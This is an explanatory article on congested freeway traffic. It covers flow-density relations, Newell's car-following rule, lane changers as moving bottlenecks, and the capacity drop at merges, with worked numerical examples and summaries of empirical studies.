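# Lane changes, moving bottlenecks and string instability in congested traffic

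## How congested traffic is described and how slowdowns travel

When a car changes lanes into a short gap on a crowded freeway, the driver behind it usually brakes, and the slowdown then passes back from car to car. Suppose a lane is moving at 30 mph, with 32 metres from the front of each car to the front of the next. A car moves from its original lane into one of these spaces in the target lane. The driver now directly behind it, the new follower, has about half as much room as before and slows down. Each driver farther back slows a second or two after the one ahead. About 16 seconds after the new follower brakes, the slowdown reaches the tenth car behind it, which was more than 300 metres back at the start and whose driver probably never saw the lane change. Ahn (2006), in *Formation and Spatial Evolution of Traffic Oscillations*, described the start of this sequence using data from two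 stretches of congested freeway, where vehicles moved into small spacings and the vehicles just upstream slowed for a while.

A slowdown that moves upstream, against the direction of travel, is called a deceleration wave. When drivers repeatedly slow down and speed up, the pattern is called a traffic oscillation or stop-and-go wave. A lane change can seriously delay the drivers behind through two mechanisms. The car may enter a faster lane slowly and hold up that lane until it gains speed, which makes it a moving bottleneck. The slowdown may also get worse as it passes from each driver to the next, a property of the line of vehicles called string instability. Both mechanisms are easier to understand after seeing how a slowdown would travel if it did not get worse.

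### Flow, density, spacing and time gap

Flow is the number of vehicles that pass a fixed point in an hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a mile of road at one instant. Both are usually counted per lane, and average speed ties them together:

flow = density × speed

So 50 vehicles on each mile of lane, all moving at 30 mph, give a flow of 1,500 vehicles per hour.

Spacing is the distance from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, and its average is one mile divided by the density. The time gap is the clear distance ahead divided by speed. In the opening example, the spacing is 32 metres and the car ahead is 5 metres long, which leaves 27 metres of clear road. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), the time gap is about 2 seconds.

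A time-space diagram shows all of this, with time on the horizontal axis, distance along the road on the vertical axis, and a line for each vehicle. The steeper the line, the faster the vehicle, and a horizontal line means the vehicle is stopped. The vertical distance between two neighbouring lines is the spacing. The horizontal distance is the time between the two vehicles passing the same spot, and the average of those times is one divided by the flow. Lines in a single lane never cross, and a lane change appears as a line that ends in one lane's diagram and starts in another's.

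When a car brakes, its line bends. The line of the car behind bends similarly, slightly later and lower down, and together the bends form a row slanting down to the right, which is the deceleration wave. In diagrams coloured by speed, a stop-and-go wave appears as a stripe of slow traffic slanting the same way, and *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025) shows stripes that run upstream for up to 50 km.

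### The triangular relation

On a fairly empty road, drivers go as fast as they wish, and every extra car adds to the flow. Beyond some density the cars get in each other's way, and every extra car reduces the flow, until at jam density nothing moves. The simplest useful model draws this as two straight lines, which form a triangle with the density axis:

free traffic: flow = u × density

congested traffic: flow = w × (jam density − density)

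Here u is the free speed and w is the speed at which changes travel upstream through congested traffic. Laval and Daganzo (2004), in *Multi-Lane Hybrid Traffic Flow Model*, gave every lane a free speed of 60 mph, an upstream wave speed of 15 mph and a jam density of 150 vehicles per mile.

These three numbers fix the capacity, which is the flow at the tip of the triangle. Both lines must give the same flow there, so 60k = 15 × (150 − k), where k is the density. That gives k = 30 vehicles per mile, and 30 × 60 = 1,800 vehicles per hour per lane. A few other points on the congested line (the time gaps assume 5-metre cars):

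| Speed (mph) | Density (vehicles per mile) | Flow (vehicles per hour) | Spacing (m) | Time gap (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (capacity) | 30 | 1,800 | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 32.2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 75 | 1,125 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 10.7 | – |

A count of 1,500 vehicles per hour is not enough to tell whether a lane is congested, because it could come from 50 vehicles per mile moving at 30 mph or 25 per mile moving at 60 mph.

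### Kinematic waves and queues

Lighthill and Whitham in 1955, and Richards independently in 1956, turned a relation of this kind into a theory of moving traffic. The theory needs only one more ingredient, which is that vehicles do not appear or vanish on the road. Suppose a boundary separates traffic with flow q₁ and density k₁ from traffic further downstream with flow q₂ and density k₂, and suppose the boundary moves at speed c. Vehicles reach it at the rate q₁ − c·k₁ and leave it at the rate q₂ − c·k₂. The two rates must be equal, so

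c = (q₂ − q₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Such a moving change in flow and density is called a kinematic wave. If traffic slows from 30 mph to 15 mph, the wave speed calculated from the table is (1,125 − 1,500) / (75 − 50) = −15 mph, where the minus sign means upstream. Any other pair of congested speeds gives the same result because their flows and densities lie on one straight line, so a mild slowdown and a full stop travel upstream at the same speed.

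The tail of a queue is different, since it has free traffic on one side. Consider a fixed bottleneck, a place where three lanes narrow to two. The two lanes can carry 3,600 vehicles per hour, which is 1,200 for each of the three lanes upstream. If 1,500 per lane arrive, a queue forms. Inside it the density is 70 vehicles per mile and the speed about 17 mph. The tail moves at (1,200 − 1,500) / (70 − 25), or 6.7 mph upstream, so the queue gains a mile every nine minutes, while any slowdown inside it runs back at 15 mph and catches up with the tail. (Real queues are often somewhat worse than this, because of the capacity drop: once a queue has formed, the flow out of the bottleneck tends to fall below what it carried before.)

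### Newell's car-following rule

Kinematic wave theory deals in flows and densities, and a lane change is a matter of individual cars. The link between them is a rule that Gordon Newell published in 2002. In congested traffic, each driver repeats the leader's path a time τ later and a distance d further back:

follower's position at time t + τ = leader's position at time t − d

If the leader is far ahead, the follower drives at the free speed. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) combines the two cases into one formula, in which the follower takes whichever position is further back, and proves that a line of identical drivers who follow it has exactly the triangular relation between flow and density. The rule is still in everyday use. For example, the simulator in *Ultra-fast Traffic Nowcasting and Control via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation* (2026) uses a version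 that treats vehicles in groups.

Both τ and d follow from the values already given. At a steady speed v the leader covers v × τ during the delay, so the spacing must be

spacing = d + v × τ

At a standstill the spacing is just d, so d is the spacing at jam density, which is 1,609 metres divided by 150, or 10.7 metres (a car length plus the space drivers leave when stopped). At capacity the spacing is 53.6 metres and the speed is 26.8 metres per second, so τ = (53.6 − 10.7) / 26.8 = 1.6 seconds. In general, d is 1 divided by the jam density, and τ is 1 divided by the product of wave speed and jam density. Dividing d by τ therefore gives the wave speed, and the numbers agree, since 10.7 metres in 1.6 seconds is 6.7 metres per second, or 15 mph.

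Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact*, call τ a reaction time. *Car following behavioral stochasticity analysis and modelling* (2019) calls it "adjusting time", which seems the better name because a driver may see the brake lights well before τ has passed. The follower takes 1.6 seconds to reach the new speed and the spacing that goes with it.

In the opening example, the slowdown reaches the tenth car behind the new follower after 10 × 1.6 = 16 seconds. That car started 322 metres behind the new follower and drives 215 metres in those 16 seconds at 30 mph, so it slows down 107 metres upstream of where the new follower did. The slowdown has therefore moved backward 107 metres in 16 seconds, which is 15 mph again, even though every car kept moving forward. Hou and colleagues use the same calculation to decide when a lane change could first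 have affected each car in a recorded line of traffic, but they fit a separate τ and d to every driver.

Under Newell's rule, every driver copies the leader's path exactly, so a disturbance, such as one caused by a lane change, neither grows nor shrinks as it travels. If one car drops from 30 to 15 mph for ten seconds, the hundredth car behind it does the same 160 seconds later, about a kilometre upstream. *Speed dependent stochasticity capacitates Newell model for synchronized flow* (2016) treats this as a defect, and the rule does fall short as a description of real drivers, since oscillations on real freeways often grow as they travel. But it is also a good baseline, because if a slowdown gets worse from car to car, drivers are doing something other than plain copying.

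### How well the numbers fit real roads

Observations have supported the claim that waves in congested traffic keep a nearly constant speed. Mauch and Cassidy (2002), in *Freeway Traffic Oscillations*, observed queues over several days and found waves moving upstream at 22 to 24 km/h (about 14 to 15 mph), whether the queue carried 850 or 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane. Kinematic wave theory predicted vehicles' positions to within about five vehicle spacings over distances of nearly a kilometre and periods of two hours.

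Larger and newer datasets show a lower speed. In *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024) analysed six days of camera recordings from a 6.75 km stretch of Interstate 24 in the United States. They marked where each vehicle fell below 15 mph and where it rose above that speed again, then joined these points from vehicle to vehicle to trace the front and tail of each wave. Among waves that travelled at least half a mile, the fronts moved upstream at 11.7 to 12.8 mph, depending on the lane, and the tails at 11.1 to 11.7 mph. Between 85% and 98% of the fronts lay close to a straight line on the time-space diagram. With a threshold of 40 mph instead of 15, that share fell to between 28% and 45%, so waves keep a constant speed mainly in slow, dense traffic. The triangular relation also does not allow fronts to move faster than tails, but on Interstate 24 they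 did, so the slow stretches grew longer as they travelled.

Even traffic without lanes behaves in roughly this way. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) measured slowdowns moving upstream at 3.7 to 4.6 metres per second (8 to 10 mph) in a disordered mix of vehicles.

A wave speed of 15 mph is at the fast end of the measured range. If the speed is 12 mph and the capacity stays at 1,800 vehicles per hour per lane, the jam density must be 180 vehicles per mile, d shrinks to 8.9 metres, and τ becomes 1.67 seconds. The delay from one driver to the next hardly changes, but the distance a slowdown covers in a given time falls by a fifth. The capacity figure is less certain and probably low for some freeways, since Mauch and Cassidy saw about 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane inside a queue.

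### Mandatory and discretionary lane changes

Lane changes can be mandatory or discretionary. A driver has to make a mandatory lane change to follow the route, such as when merging from a ramp or moving toward an exit. A discretionary lane change is optional, and drivers usually make one to go faster. Mankowski, Mushtaq and Guo (2025), in *A car-following framework for traffic instability and lane changes*, credit the distinction to Yang and Koutsopoulos, whose traffic simulator MITSIM handled the two cases separately. The probability that a simulated driver would attempt a mandatory change approached 1 as the driver neared the last point for making it. For a discretionary change, the driver compared conditions in the current and adjacent lanes and looked for a chance to gain speed.

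Drivers who want to get past a truck can wait for a better gap than drivers who are about to miss an exit. Mandatory lane changes can therefore be expected to use short gaps more often than discretionary ones. *Using Drift Diffusion Model to Analyze Cars' Lane Change Decisions* (2025) examined cars behind heavy vehicles on Interstate 395. Drivers moved over sooner when they were close behind the heavy vehicle, when the adjacent lane was faster, and when that lane had a larger gap, including more distance to the car that would end up behind them. Findings about discretionary changes do not necessarily apply to mandatory ones, or the reverse. Hou and colleagues, for instance, excluded merges and exits from their data.

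A lane change also depends on the driver behind. Hidas used video recordings to sort lane changes into free, cooperative and forced. In a free change, nobody has to adjust. In a cooperative one, the driver behind makes room, and in a forced one, the car moves in and the driver behind has to give way.

### Levels of driving automation

Software now makes some of these decisions. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale for how much the software does, from level 0 (no automation) to level 5. Warnings do not count as automation, so a blind-spot light does not raise a car's level.

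Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At level 1, the system controls either speed or steering. The common example is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle ahead. At level 2, the system controls both, and the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to correct it. An assisted lane change, in which the car steers itself into the next lane while the driver supervises, is a level 2 feature.

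From level 3 upward, the system performs the complete driving task while engaged. A level 3 car can still prompt a human to take over. A level 4 car needs no supervising human within the area and conditions its makers designed it for, and can carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Level 5 would have no such limits. People often call cars at both levels 2 and 4 "self-driving", but when a level 2 car changes lanes into a short gap, a human may have requested the move and could have stopped it, whereas at level 4 the software alone selected the gap.

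## A lane-changing vehicle as a moving bottleneck

A moving bottleneck is a vehicle that travels more slowly than the surrounding traffic and limits the rate at which other vehicles can pass it. The idea comes from research on slow trucks and convoys. Gazis and Herman (1992), in *The Moving and “Phantom” Bottlenecks*, concluded that a queue forms behind a slow vehicle in one lane of a multilane highway when traffic arrives from upstream at more than a critical rate. Newell (1998), in *A moving bottleneck*, simplified the problem by using a frame of reference that moves with the slow vehicle. The vehicle is stationary in that frame, so the methods for a fixed bottleneck apply.

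The number of vehicles that pass the slow one each hour follows from the same reasoning as the speed of a kinematic wave:

passing rate = flow − density × speed of the slow vehicle

Suppose a truck drives at 30 mph on a two-lane road, and the traffic ahead of it flows at 2,090 vehicles per hour and 62.5 mph, which gives a density of 33.4 vehicles per mile. Vehicles then pass the truck at a rate of 2,090 − 33.4 × 30, or about 1,090 vehicles per hour. If more drivers than that want to pass, a queue grows behind the truck.

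### Experiments with slow vehicles

In *Moving Bottlenecks*, Muñoz and Daganzo (2004) measured how many vehicles get past a moving bottleneck. Late in a morning rush hour in June 2000, they had a test car drive at a steady, reduced speed across the Richmond–San Rafael Bridge near San Francisco, which has two lanes in each direction and no entrances or exits for 5.5 miles. Once a queue had formed, the people in the car counted the vehicles passing them in 10-second intervals. After about ten intervals, the car changed speed and they started again. Neither hazard lights nor a large truck following close behind the test car made a clear difference to the counts.

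The flow ahead of the test car rose with the car's speed. As a rough fit, Muñoz and Daganzo drew a straight line from 1,600 vehicles per hour for a stopped vehicle to 2,500 at 55 mph, which gives the example's 2,090 at 30 mph. This contradicted the earlier theories of Gazis and Herman and of Newell, which both imply that the flow ahead of the slow vehicle is the same whatever its speed, if speed in free traffic does not depend on density. A second experiment, on Interstate 80, supported the same conclusion as the bridge experiment, but some drivers there escaped the queue through a carpool lane or the extra lanes near ramps.

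The test car never went slower than 30 mph, for safety, so Muñoz and Daganzo used other evidence for the lower end of the line. They set it at 1,600 vehicles per hour, midway between the estimated 1,400 that get past a blocked lane on a two-lane freeway and the 1,800 that one lane discharges at a traffic signal.

Muñoz and Daganzo found an unplanned moving bottleneck in 1993 detector records from Interstate 880 in Oakland. Free-flowing traffic across five lanes suddenly thinned out, and the lull lasted longer at each detector further downstream. From the timing, they worked out that something was travelling at 72 km/h and that about ten vehicles had passed it in 75 seconds. The flow ahead of it was only 1,500 to 1,800 vehicles per hour over all five lanes, while the queue behind carried more than 9,500. An ordinary slow car could hardly have done this on such a wide road. They suspected a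 police car that other drivers hesitated to pass.

### A closed lane, a slow truck and a lane changer

A closed lane blocks traffic at a fixed location until it reopens. Vehicles in that lane have to merge into the open lanes, and the flow past the closure cannot exceed those lanes' capacity.

A slow truck creates a bottleneck that moves downstream with it. The truck may hold up its lane for miles, but drivers can pass in the next lane, and the number who do depends on the truck's speed.

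A vehicle that moves into a faster lane usually takes a few seconds to match that lane's speed. Until then, the vehicles behind cannot pass it without leaving the lane, so they are limited to its speed while the vehicles ahead keep moving away. The amount of disruption depends mainly on the speed difference and how quickly the vehicle accelerates.

### The void ahead of the lane changer

Consider a car that enters a lane moving at 20 metres per second (45 mph) while doing only 10 metres per second itself. It accelerates at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 / 1.5 = 6.7 seconds to match the lane. In that time the vehicle ahead travels 133 metres and the car travels 100 metres. The distance between them has grown by 33 metres. This extra space is the void, and in general

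void = (speed difference)² / (2 × acceleration)

At 20 metres per second, a 33-metre void takes 1.7 seconds to pass a fixed point. In a lane that carries 1,800 vehicles per hour, one vehicle passes every 2 seconds, so the void takes the place of about 0.8 of a vehicle. The lane-changing car also takes up a normal 2-second slot in its new lane, but it frees a similar slot in its original lane.

The formula squares the speed difference, so it matters far more than the acceleration. The last row of the table shows a vehicle with weaker acceleration, such as a truck.

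| Entry speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Time to reach 20 m/s (s) | Void (m) | Void (s) | Passages lost at 1,800 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 33 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 75 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 50 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that the car starts at a normal spacing behind its new leader, which is 40 metres at this speed and flow. Drivers often accept less, which is the start of relaxation. A car that moves in 20 metres behind its leader ends up 53 metres behind it, only 13 metres more than the normal spacing, so the loss falls from 0.8 of a passage to about 0.3.

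Even a full-sized void may cause no extra delay if it closes or another vehicle fills it. If the leader slows to 10 metres per second for a few seconds, the lane changer closes the 33-metre void in 3.3 seconds, and the traffic ahead would have delayed everyone by that much anyway. Another vehicle can also move into the void at the speed of the lane. With the lane changer 73 metres behind its leader, a vehicle halfway between them would have almost normal spacing on both sides.

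A lane change also doesn't reduce the flow when the lane has spare capacity. At 900 vehicles per hour, the new follower is on average 4 seconds behind the leader and may hardly need to brake. A few drivers may lose some seconds, but the same number of vehicles get through in the hour. A void reduces the hourly count only if vehicles are waiting to use the road and the void is still open when it passes the end of the bottleneck.

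### The Laval and Daganzo model

Laval and Daganzo built a simulation around this mechanism. It works as follows:

1. Every lane is a separate stream of traffic with its own triangular relation between flow and density.
2. Drivers want to move into a faster lane. The fraction who want to do so each second is the speed difference divided by the free speed, divided again by a time constant of 3 seconds. If one lane moves at 15 mph, the next at 45 mph and the free speed is 60 mph, a sixth of the drivers in the slow lane want to move over in any given second.
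3. The target lane has limited room. A lane with 75 vehicles per mile can accept 1,125 per hour, for example, and the drivers already in it compete for that room with those who want to enter, on a first-come, first-served basis.
4. The simulation converts the resulting rate of lane changes into individual vehicles at random moments.
5. Each of these vehicles enters at the speed of its original lane. It then accelerates like a typical car, or more slowly if the traffic ahead is in the way.
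6. Until it has caught up with the lane, no vehicle in the target lane can pass it.

An earlier version treated slow vehicles as obstructions in a single stream, so its users had to guess how many other vehicles could pass them. Modeling the lanes separately removes the need to guess, because the passing rate within a lane is zero. One lane change can also lead to others. When the target lane slows behind the entering car, the lane beyond the target lane becomes more attractive, and some drivers move there.

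The last three steps are essential. Laval and Daganzo ran the model without them on a road narrowing from two lanes to one, so that traffic changed lanes like a fluid and took on the new speed at once. The outflow was then exactly what ordinary kinematic wave theory gives for a single stream, with no drop. In this model, lane changes reduce the outflow only if the vehicles need time to accelerate.

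The main test simulated a three-lane freeway that loses a lane. As demand grew, the outflow reached 2,890 vehicles per hour. Then a queue formed and the outflow fell by about 8%, to 2,656. Measurements where the M4 near London and Interstate 494 in Minneapolis lose a lane had shown reductions of 6 to 12%. Both simulated flows are well below the 3,600 vehicles per hour that two undisturbed lanes can carry under the same settings, so the lane changes reduced the outflow even before the queue formed.

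Laval and Daganzo then simulated the slow-vehicle experiments without changing any settings. Capacity was lowest when the obstruction moved at about 30 mph. It rose at higher obstruction speeds, which matched the measurements reasonably well, and also at lower ones.

The explanation is where drivers change lanes. Close to the obstruction, the blocked lane is much slower than the open one, so each change leaves a large void. When the obstruction moves faster, the speed difference and the voids are smaller. When it has almost stopped, many drivers change lanes far upstream, where both lanes still move at similar speeds, so these changes also leave smaller voids.

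No measurements confirm the simulated behaviour below 30 mph, because the test cars were not driven at those speeds. In that range, the simulation also differs from Muñoz and Daganzo's straight line, which rises from a standstill. The low-speed result also depends on the rule that a larger speed difference always makes drivers more willing to change lanes. Laval and Daganzo acknowledged that a very large difference should discourage them.

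### The size of the capacity drop

The capacity drop lowers the outflow from a bottleneck just when vehicles have started to queue. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects*, collected earlier measurements of the drop, which ranged from 3 to 18% between sites and from 5 to 18% at different times at a single merge. Leclercq, Knoop and colleagues (2016), in *Capacity drops at merges*, gave a range of 10 to 30% below the highest flow observed in free traffic.

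Some of this spread may come from the choice of baseline, because the later flow looks worse when compared with a brief peak before the breakdown than with a ten-minute average. Where flow is measured can matter too. Coifman and Kim (2011), in *Extended bottlenecks, the fundamental relationship, and capacity drop on freeways*, found subtle effects on flow and speed more than a mile downstream of a lane drop, so a bottleneck extends along a stretch of road rather than sitting at a single point.

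### Lane changes and the capacity drop at merges

The most detailed evidence for blaming lane changes comes from a merge on northbound Interstate 805 in San Diego. In *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity*, Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005) filmed the merge from nearby overpasses during 20 morning rush periods and counted the vehicles from the video by hand.

On 21 October 2003, the merge discharged 9,600 vehicles per hour until 6:16 a.m., when the number of vehicles on a 240-metre stretch of the shoulder lane (the lane that ramp traffic enters) reached 16. Drivers began to move out of the slow shoulder lane, and lane changes in the two lanes nearest the ramp rose from about 550 to 1,200 per hour. The queue spread sideways across the freeway, and the outflow fell to 8,700 vehicles per hour, a loss of nearly 10%. The threshold of 16 vehicles held consistently on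 other days.

At 6:21, Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad used ramp metering, in which a signal controls how many vehicles enter from the ramp, to reduce the ramp flow from 740 to 400 vehicles per hour. Lane changing fell immediately. By 6:33 the queue at the merge had cleared and the shoulder lane was back below 16 vehicles. At 6:37 they let the ramp flow return to 740, and the outflow rose back to 9,600. Four minutes later the shoulder lane filled up again, lane changes increased, and the outflow fell to 8,750.

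This is stronger evidence than a correlation on one morning, because the drop disappeared and came back as the researchers changed the ramp flow. However, metering simultaneously reduces the number of merging vehicles, shortens the shoulder-lane queue and raises speeds, and any of these could help the outflow recover.

The worked example allows a rough check. Lane changes rose by 650 per hour. If each one removed 0.8 of a passage, they would account for 520 of the 900 vehicles per hour that the merge lost. To account for all 900, each would have to remove 1.4 passages, which at the same acceleration means entering about 13 metres per second slower than the target lane. Such a difference is possible next to a queue, but large. However, the count left out lane changes further from the ramp. Lane changes could therefore explain much of the drop, but we cannot conclude from this arithmetic that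 they explain all of it. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad doubted that lane changing alone was enough.

Later trials with automatic metering gave less clear results. A queue from further downstream spoiled the trial on one of three mornings. On another morning, the outflow fell from 9,650 to 8,600 vehicles per hour, recovered briefly to 9,250 under metering, and dropped again when the ramp flow rose to 900. At a second merge, in Orange County, capacity stayed high despite a heavy ramp flow, as long as few vehicles arrived in the freeway's shoulder lane. Crowding in that lane seems to matter more than the number of merging vehicles.

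Laval, Cassidy and Daganzo (2007), in *Impacts of Lane Changes at Merge Bottlenecks*, applied the lane-change model to a merge. The model reproduced the fall in outflow, the number of lane changes and the recovery under metering, and only one of its four parameters was adjusted by running it. This makes the mechanism credible, particularly because the model matched the lane changes as well as the flow, but it does not rule out another mechanism that would fit equally well.

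Leclercq and colleagues expressed the same mechanism in formulas. They assumed that vehicles enter at points spread evenly along the merging area, start at the speed of their original lane and accelerate at a limited rate. Acceleration had one of the largest effects on capacity. When the assumed acceleration of cars rose from 1 to 2.5 metres per second squared, the capacity of the lane next to the ramp rose by 17%. The share of traffic coming from the ramp had almost no effect on that lane's capacity. When fewer vehicles merged, each one entered more slowly and left a larger void, which nearly offset the reduction in their number.

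For a merge on the M6 near Manchester, the formulas gave 5,305 vehicles per hour against a measured average of 5,380. The errors in individual lanes were larger, at 6 to 9%, but partly offset one another in the total.

### Counting a lane changer twice

Jin (2018), in *A kinematic wave theory of lane-changing traffic flow*, proposed a different way for lane changes to reduce capacity, one that does not involve voids. A vehicle that is moving from one lane to another takes up room in both, so Jin counted it twice for as long as the manoeuvre lasts. The extra share of vehicles is the lane-changing intensity:

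intensity = (number of lane changes × duration of each) / (number of vehicles × time each spends on the section)

Jin's example is a 1,000-foot section just after two three-lane roads merge into one. At 60 mph, a vehicle crosses it in 11.4 seconds. One lane change occurs for every two vehicles, and each takes 2.5 seconds, so the lane-changing intensity is 0.5 × 2.5 / 11.4 = 0.11. Capacity falls in proportion to 1 / (1 + intensity), so an intensity of 0.1 reduces it by 9.1%.

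The result depends heavily on how the start and end of a lane change are defined. Jin applied the method to vehicle trajectories from Interstate 80. Lane changes reduced capacity by 8% if each was defined as the time the car took to move sideways by its own width, and by 18% if defined as the time it took to move one and a half widths. The traffic was the same in both cases, and only the calculated capacity without lane changes, which nobody had observed, differed. The model also assumes equal speeds in all lanes, so it leaves out the slow entry central to Laval and Daganzo's account.

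Jin, Gan and Lebacque (2013), in *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop*, pointed out that systematic lane changes can reduce a road's capacity without causing a capacity drop, the sudden fall in outflow when a queue forms. If drivers change lanes just as often before and after the queue forms, the outflow is lower throughout but does not drop. Lane changes can explain the drop only if they become more frequent or more disruptive at that moment. Both probably happened in San Diego, where the number of lane changes doubled and many drivers were leaving a slow lane. Jin also showed that a drop would occur if lane-changing intensity jumped at a critical density.

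### Where lane changes do the most harm

Voids also differ in how long they last. In *Capacity-drop at extended bottlenecks*, Chen and Ahn (2018) used calculations and simulations to study merges, exits and weaving sections, where entering and leaving traffic cross paths. Like Laval and Daganzo, they assumed that lane changers have limited acceleration. They then examined what happens when several voids form near one another.

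Lane changes near the downstream end of the bottleneck were the most likely to leave lasting voids. A void that opens further upstream must first cross disturbed traffic, where another vehicle may move into it or slow the traffic ahead of it. A void that opens at the very end passes directly into free traffic, and the capacity is lost. The trajectory data in *Evaluation of Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Lane-Changing at the Freeway Weaving Area* are consistent with this explanation, since the large gaps lay downstream of the places with the most lane changes.

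Vehicles that leave the freeway have the opposite effect because they free up space. Chen and Ahn found the smallest drop when vehicles merged downstream of the exiting traffic, where they could use the vacancies it had left, and the largest when they merged upstream of it. A balance between entering and exiting traffic also kept the drop small. The number of lane changes is therefore a poor measure of their harm, because the same number can cause a larger or smaller drop depending on where and in what order they happen.

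### Slow acceleration without lane changes

Jin and colleagues noted that capacity drops also occur in tunnels, on curves and on uphill stretches. Drivers do not have to merge there, so a lane-change explanation that works at ramps cannot cover every case. The main alternative explanation is that drivers accelerate too slowly as they leave a queue.

Under the triangular relation, if drivers are still doing 30 mph as they pass the narrowest point, the lane carries 1,500 vehicles per hour instead of 1,800, or 17% less. With unlimited acceleration, they would pass that point at full speed and flow would not drop.

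Hattori and Wada (2025), in *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks*, developed this idea for a road that loses a lane. Their model treats all lanes as one stream, so it contains no individual lane changers. It narrows the road gradually and limits acceleration. When the road went from two lanes to one over 100 metres, the outflow settled 26% below capacity if vehicles could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and 34% below if they could accelerate at only 1. When the road narrowed over a kilometre, the drop was only 7% because drivers had more distance to gain speed.

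Hattori and Wada also varied the lane-changing intensity, which they took from Jin's earlier work. More lane changing went with a smaller drop:

| Lane-changing intensity | Capacity drop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% |
| 0.2 | 22.2% |
| 0.4 | 18.1% |
| 0.6 | 13.4% |

Hattori and Wada explain that this pattern follows from how they set up the calculation, so it does not show that lane changes help. They applied the intensity only at the upstream end of the bottleneck. An intensity of 0.6 reduces the two lanes there to the equivalent of 1.25, while the single lane at the downstream end keeps its full capacity. The simulated road then narrows from 1.25 lanes to 1 instead of from 2 to 1, and a gentler narrowing gives a smaller drop. The result could have been quite different if the lane changes had also reduced capacity at the downstream end.

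The model was tested on an hour of trajectories from a merge on the Hanshin Expressway in Osaka, where flow fell 8%, from 1,396 to 1,283 vehicles per hour. The model reproduced how speeds recovered along the road. But it was given the lower flow as an input, so the test does not show that it can predict the size of a drop in flow.

In the same data, congestion began at a flow below the model's estimated capacity for the merge, which the explanation did not account for. Hattori and Wada suggested that lane changes at the merge may have disturbed the traffic, or that the merging vehicles may have acted as moving bottlenecks until they gained speed. In either case, lane changes could start the queue, and slow acceleration could then keep the outflow low.

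### Hesitation, voids and waves

Han and colleagues examined the trajectories of individual drivers they had filmed with drones at two weaving sections in Nanjing. Under Newell's rule, a driver starts to accelerate a fixed time after the leader does. Some drivers took several seconds longer, and Han and colleagues called them hesitant. The term describes a temporary state, not a cautious type of driver. Sudden braking ahead or an aggressive lane change could cause it, as could weak acceleration in trucks.

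Each hesitation opens a void whose length is the extra delay multiplied by the difference between the free speed and the driver's speed before accelerating. At the first site, about 18 to 36% of vehicles hesitated, depending on the five-minute interval. They were typically moving at about 11 metres per second, compared with a free speed of 22, and their average delay was between 2 and 3 seconds. The resulting voids are roughly 30 metres long, close to the 33 metres for the slow lane changer in the worked example, even though most of these drivers may not have changed lanes.

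A hesitant driver also sends a deceleration wave upstream. If that wave meets the void of another hesitant driver further back, the void shrinks, because the vehicle ahead of it slows down and the driver behind closes up. In one of the model's test cases, a third of the drivers hesitate for 2 seconds on average, in traffic that could otherwise carry 2,000 vehicles per hour per lane. The outflow is about 1,690 if the voids stay open and 1,765 if waves can shrink them.

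Han and colleagues used this to explain why observed outflows are lower from jams that travel upstream than from queues at fixed bottlenecks. At a fixed bottleneck, drivers hesitate at scattered places, so waves often run into voids. In a travelling jam, drivers start to accelerate one after another, each further back than the last, and the waves rarely reach an open void. Leclercq and colleagues had found a related effect at merges, where allowing waves and voids to interact raised the calculated capacity by 15 to 20%.

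The model's average error in the outflow was 2.1% at one Nanjing site and 1.5% at the other. These errors are small partly because the outflow varied little. Using each site's average flow as the prediction for every interval would have given errors of about 3%. The model also took its inputs, such as the share of hesitant drivers, from the same intervals whose outflow it estimated.

The model's assumption about lane changes matters more for whether they cause the capacity drop. It includes them only as one possible trigger of hesitation, and does not separate them from braking or weak acceleration. It also leaves out vehicles that move in to fill voids. Its accuracy therefore supports the idea that delayed acceleration lowers the outflow, but does not show how many of the delays began with a lane change. Finding that share would require tracing each hesitation in the trajectories to its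 cause.

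## What a short-gap lane change does to the vehicles behind

A car that enters a lane at the same speed as the traffic there leaves no void ahead of it, but it takes up room that the driver behind was using. Suppose the target lane is moving at 15 metres per second (34 mph). With d at 10.7 metres and τ at 1.6 seconds, as before, the normal spacing is 10.7 + 15 × 1.6 = 34.7 metres. A car that moves into the middle of one of these spacings splits it into two of about 17.4 metres. To restore both to normal, the lane changer has to fall 17.4 metres further behind its new leader, and the new follower has to fall 34.7 metres further behind that same leader.

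In a lane moving at 15 metres per second, the new follower can lose that distance by slowing to 13.5 metres per second for about 23 seconds, which is a mild disturbance, or to 10 metres per second for about 7 seconds, which usually requires braking. Either way, the final spacing is the same and the follower ends up about 2.3 seconds behind where it would have been. How sharply the follower slows depends largely on when the driver starts to slow and how long they tolerate a short spacing.

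### Anticipation

Many new followers react before the car has crossed the line, because they see an indicator or notice the car edging sideways. This stage is anticipation. Ma and Ahn (2008), in *Comparisons of Speed-Spacing Relations Under General Car Following Versus Lane Changing*, measured how long a lane change disturbed normal car following at two freeway sites:

| Driver | Before the lane change (s) | After the lane change (s) |
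|---|---|---|
| Lane changer | 8 | 14 |
| New follower | 12 | 16 |
| Follower in the original lane | 4 | 8 |

The durations did not depend on whether the lane change was mandatory or discretionary.

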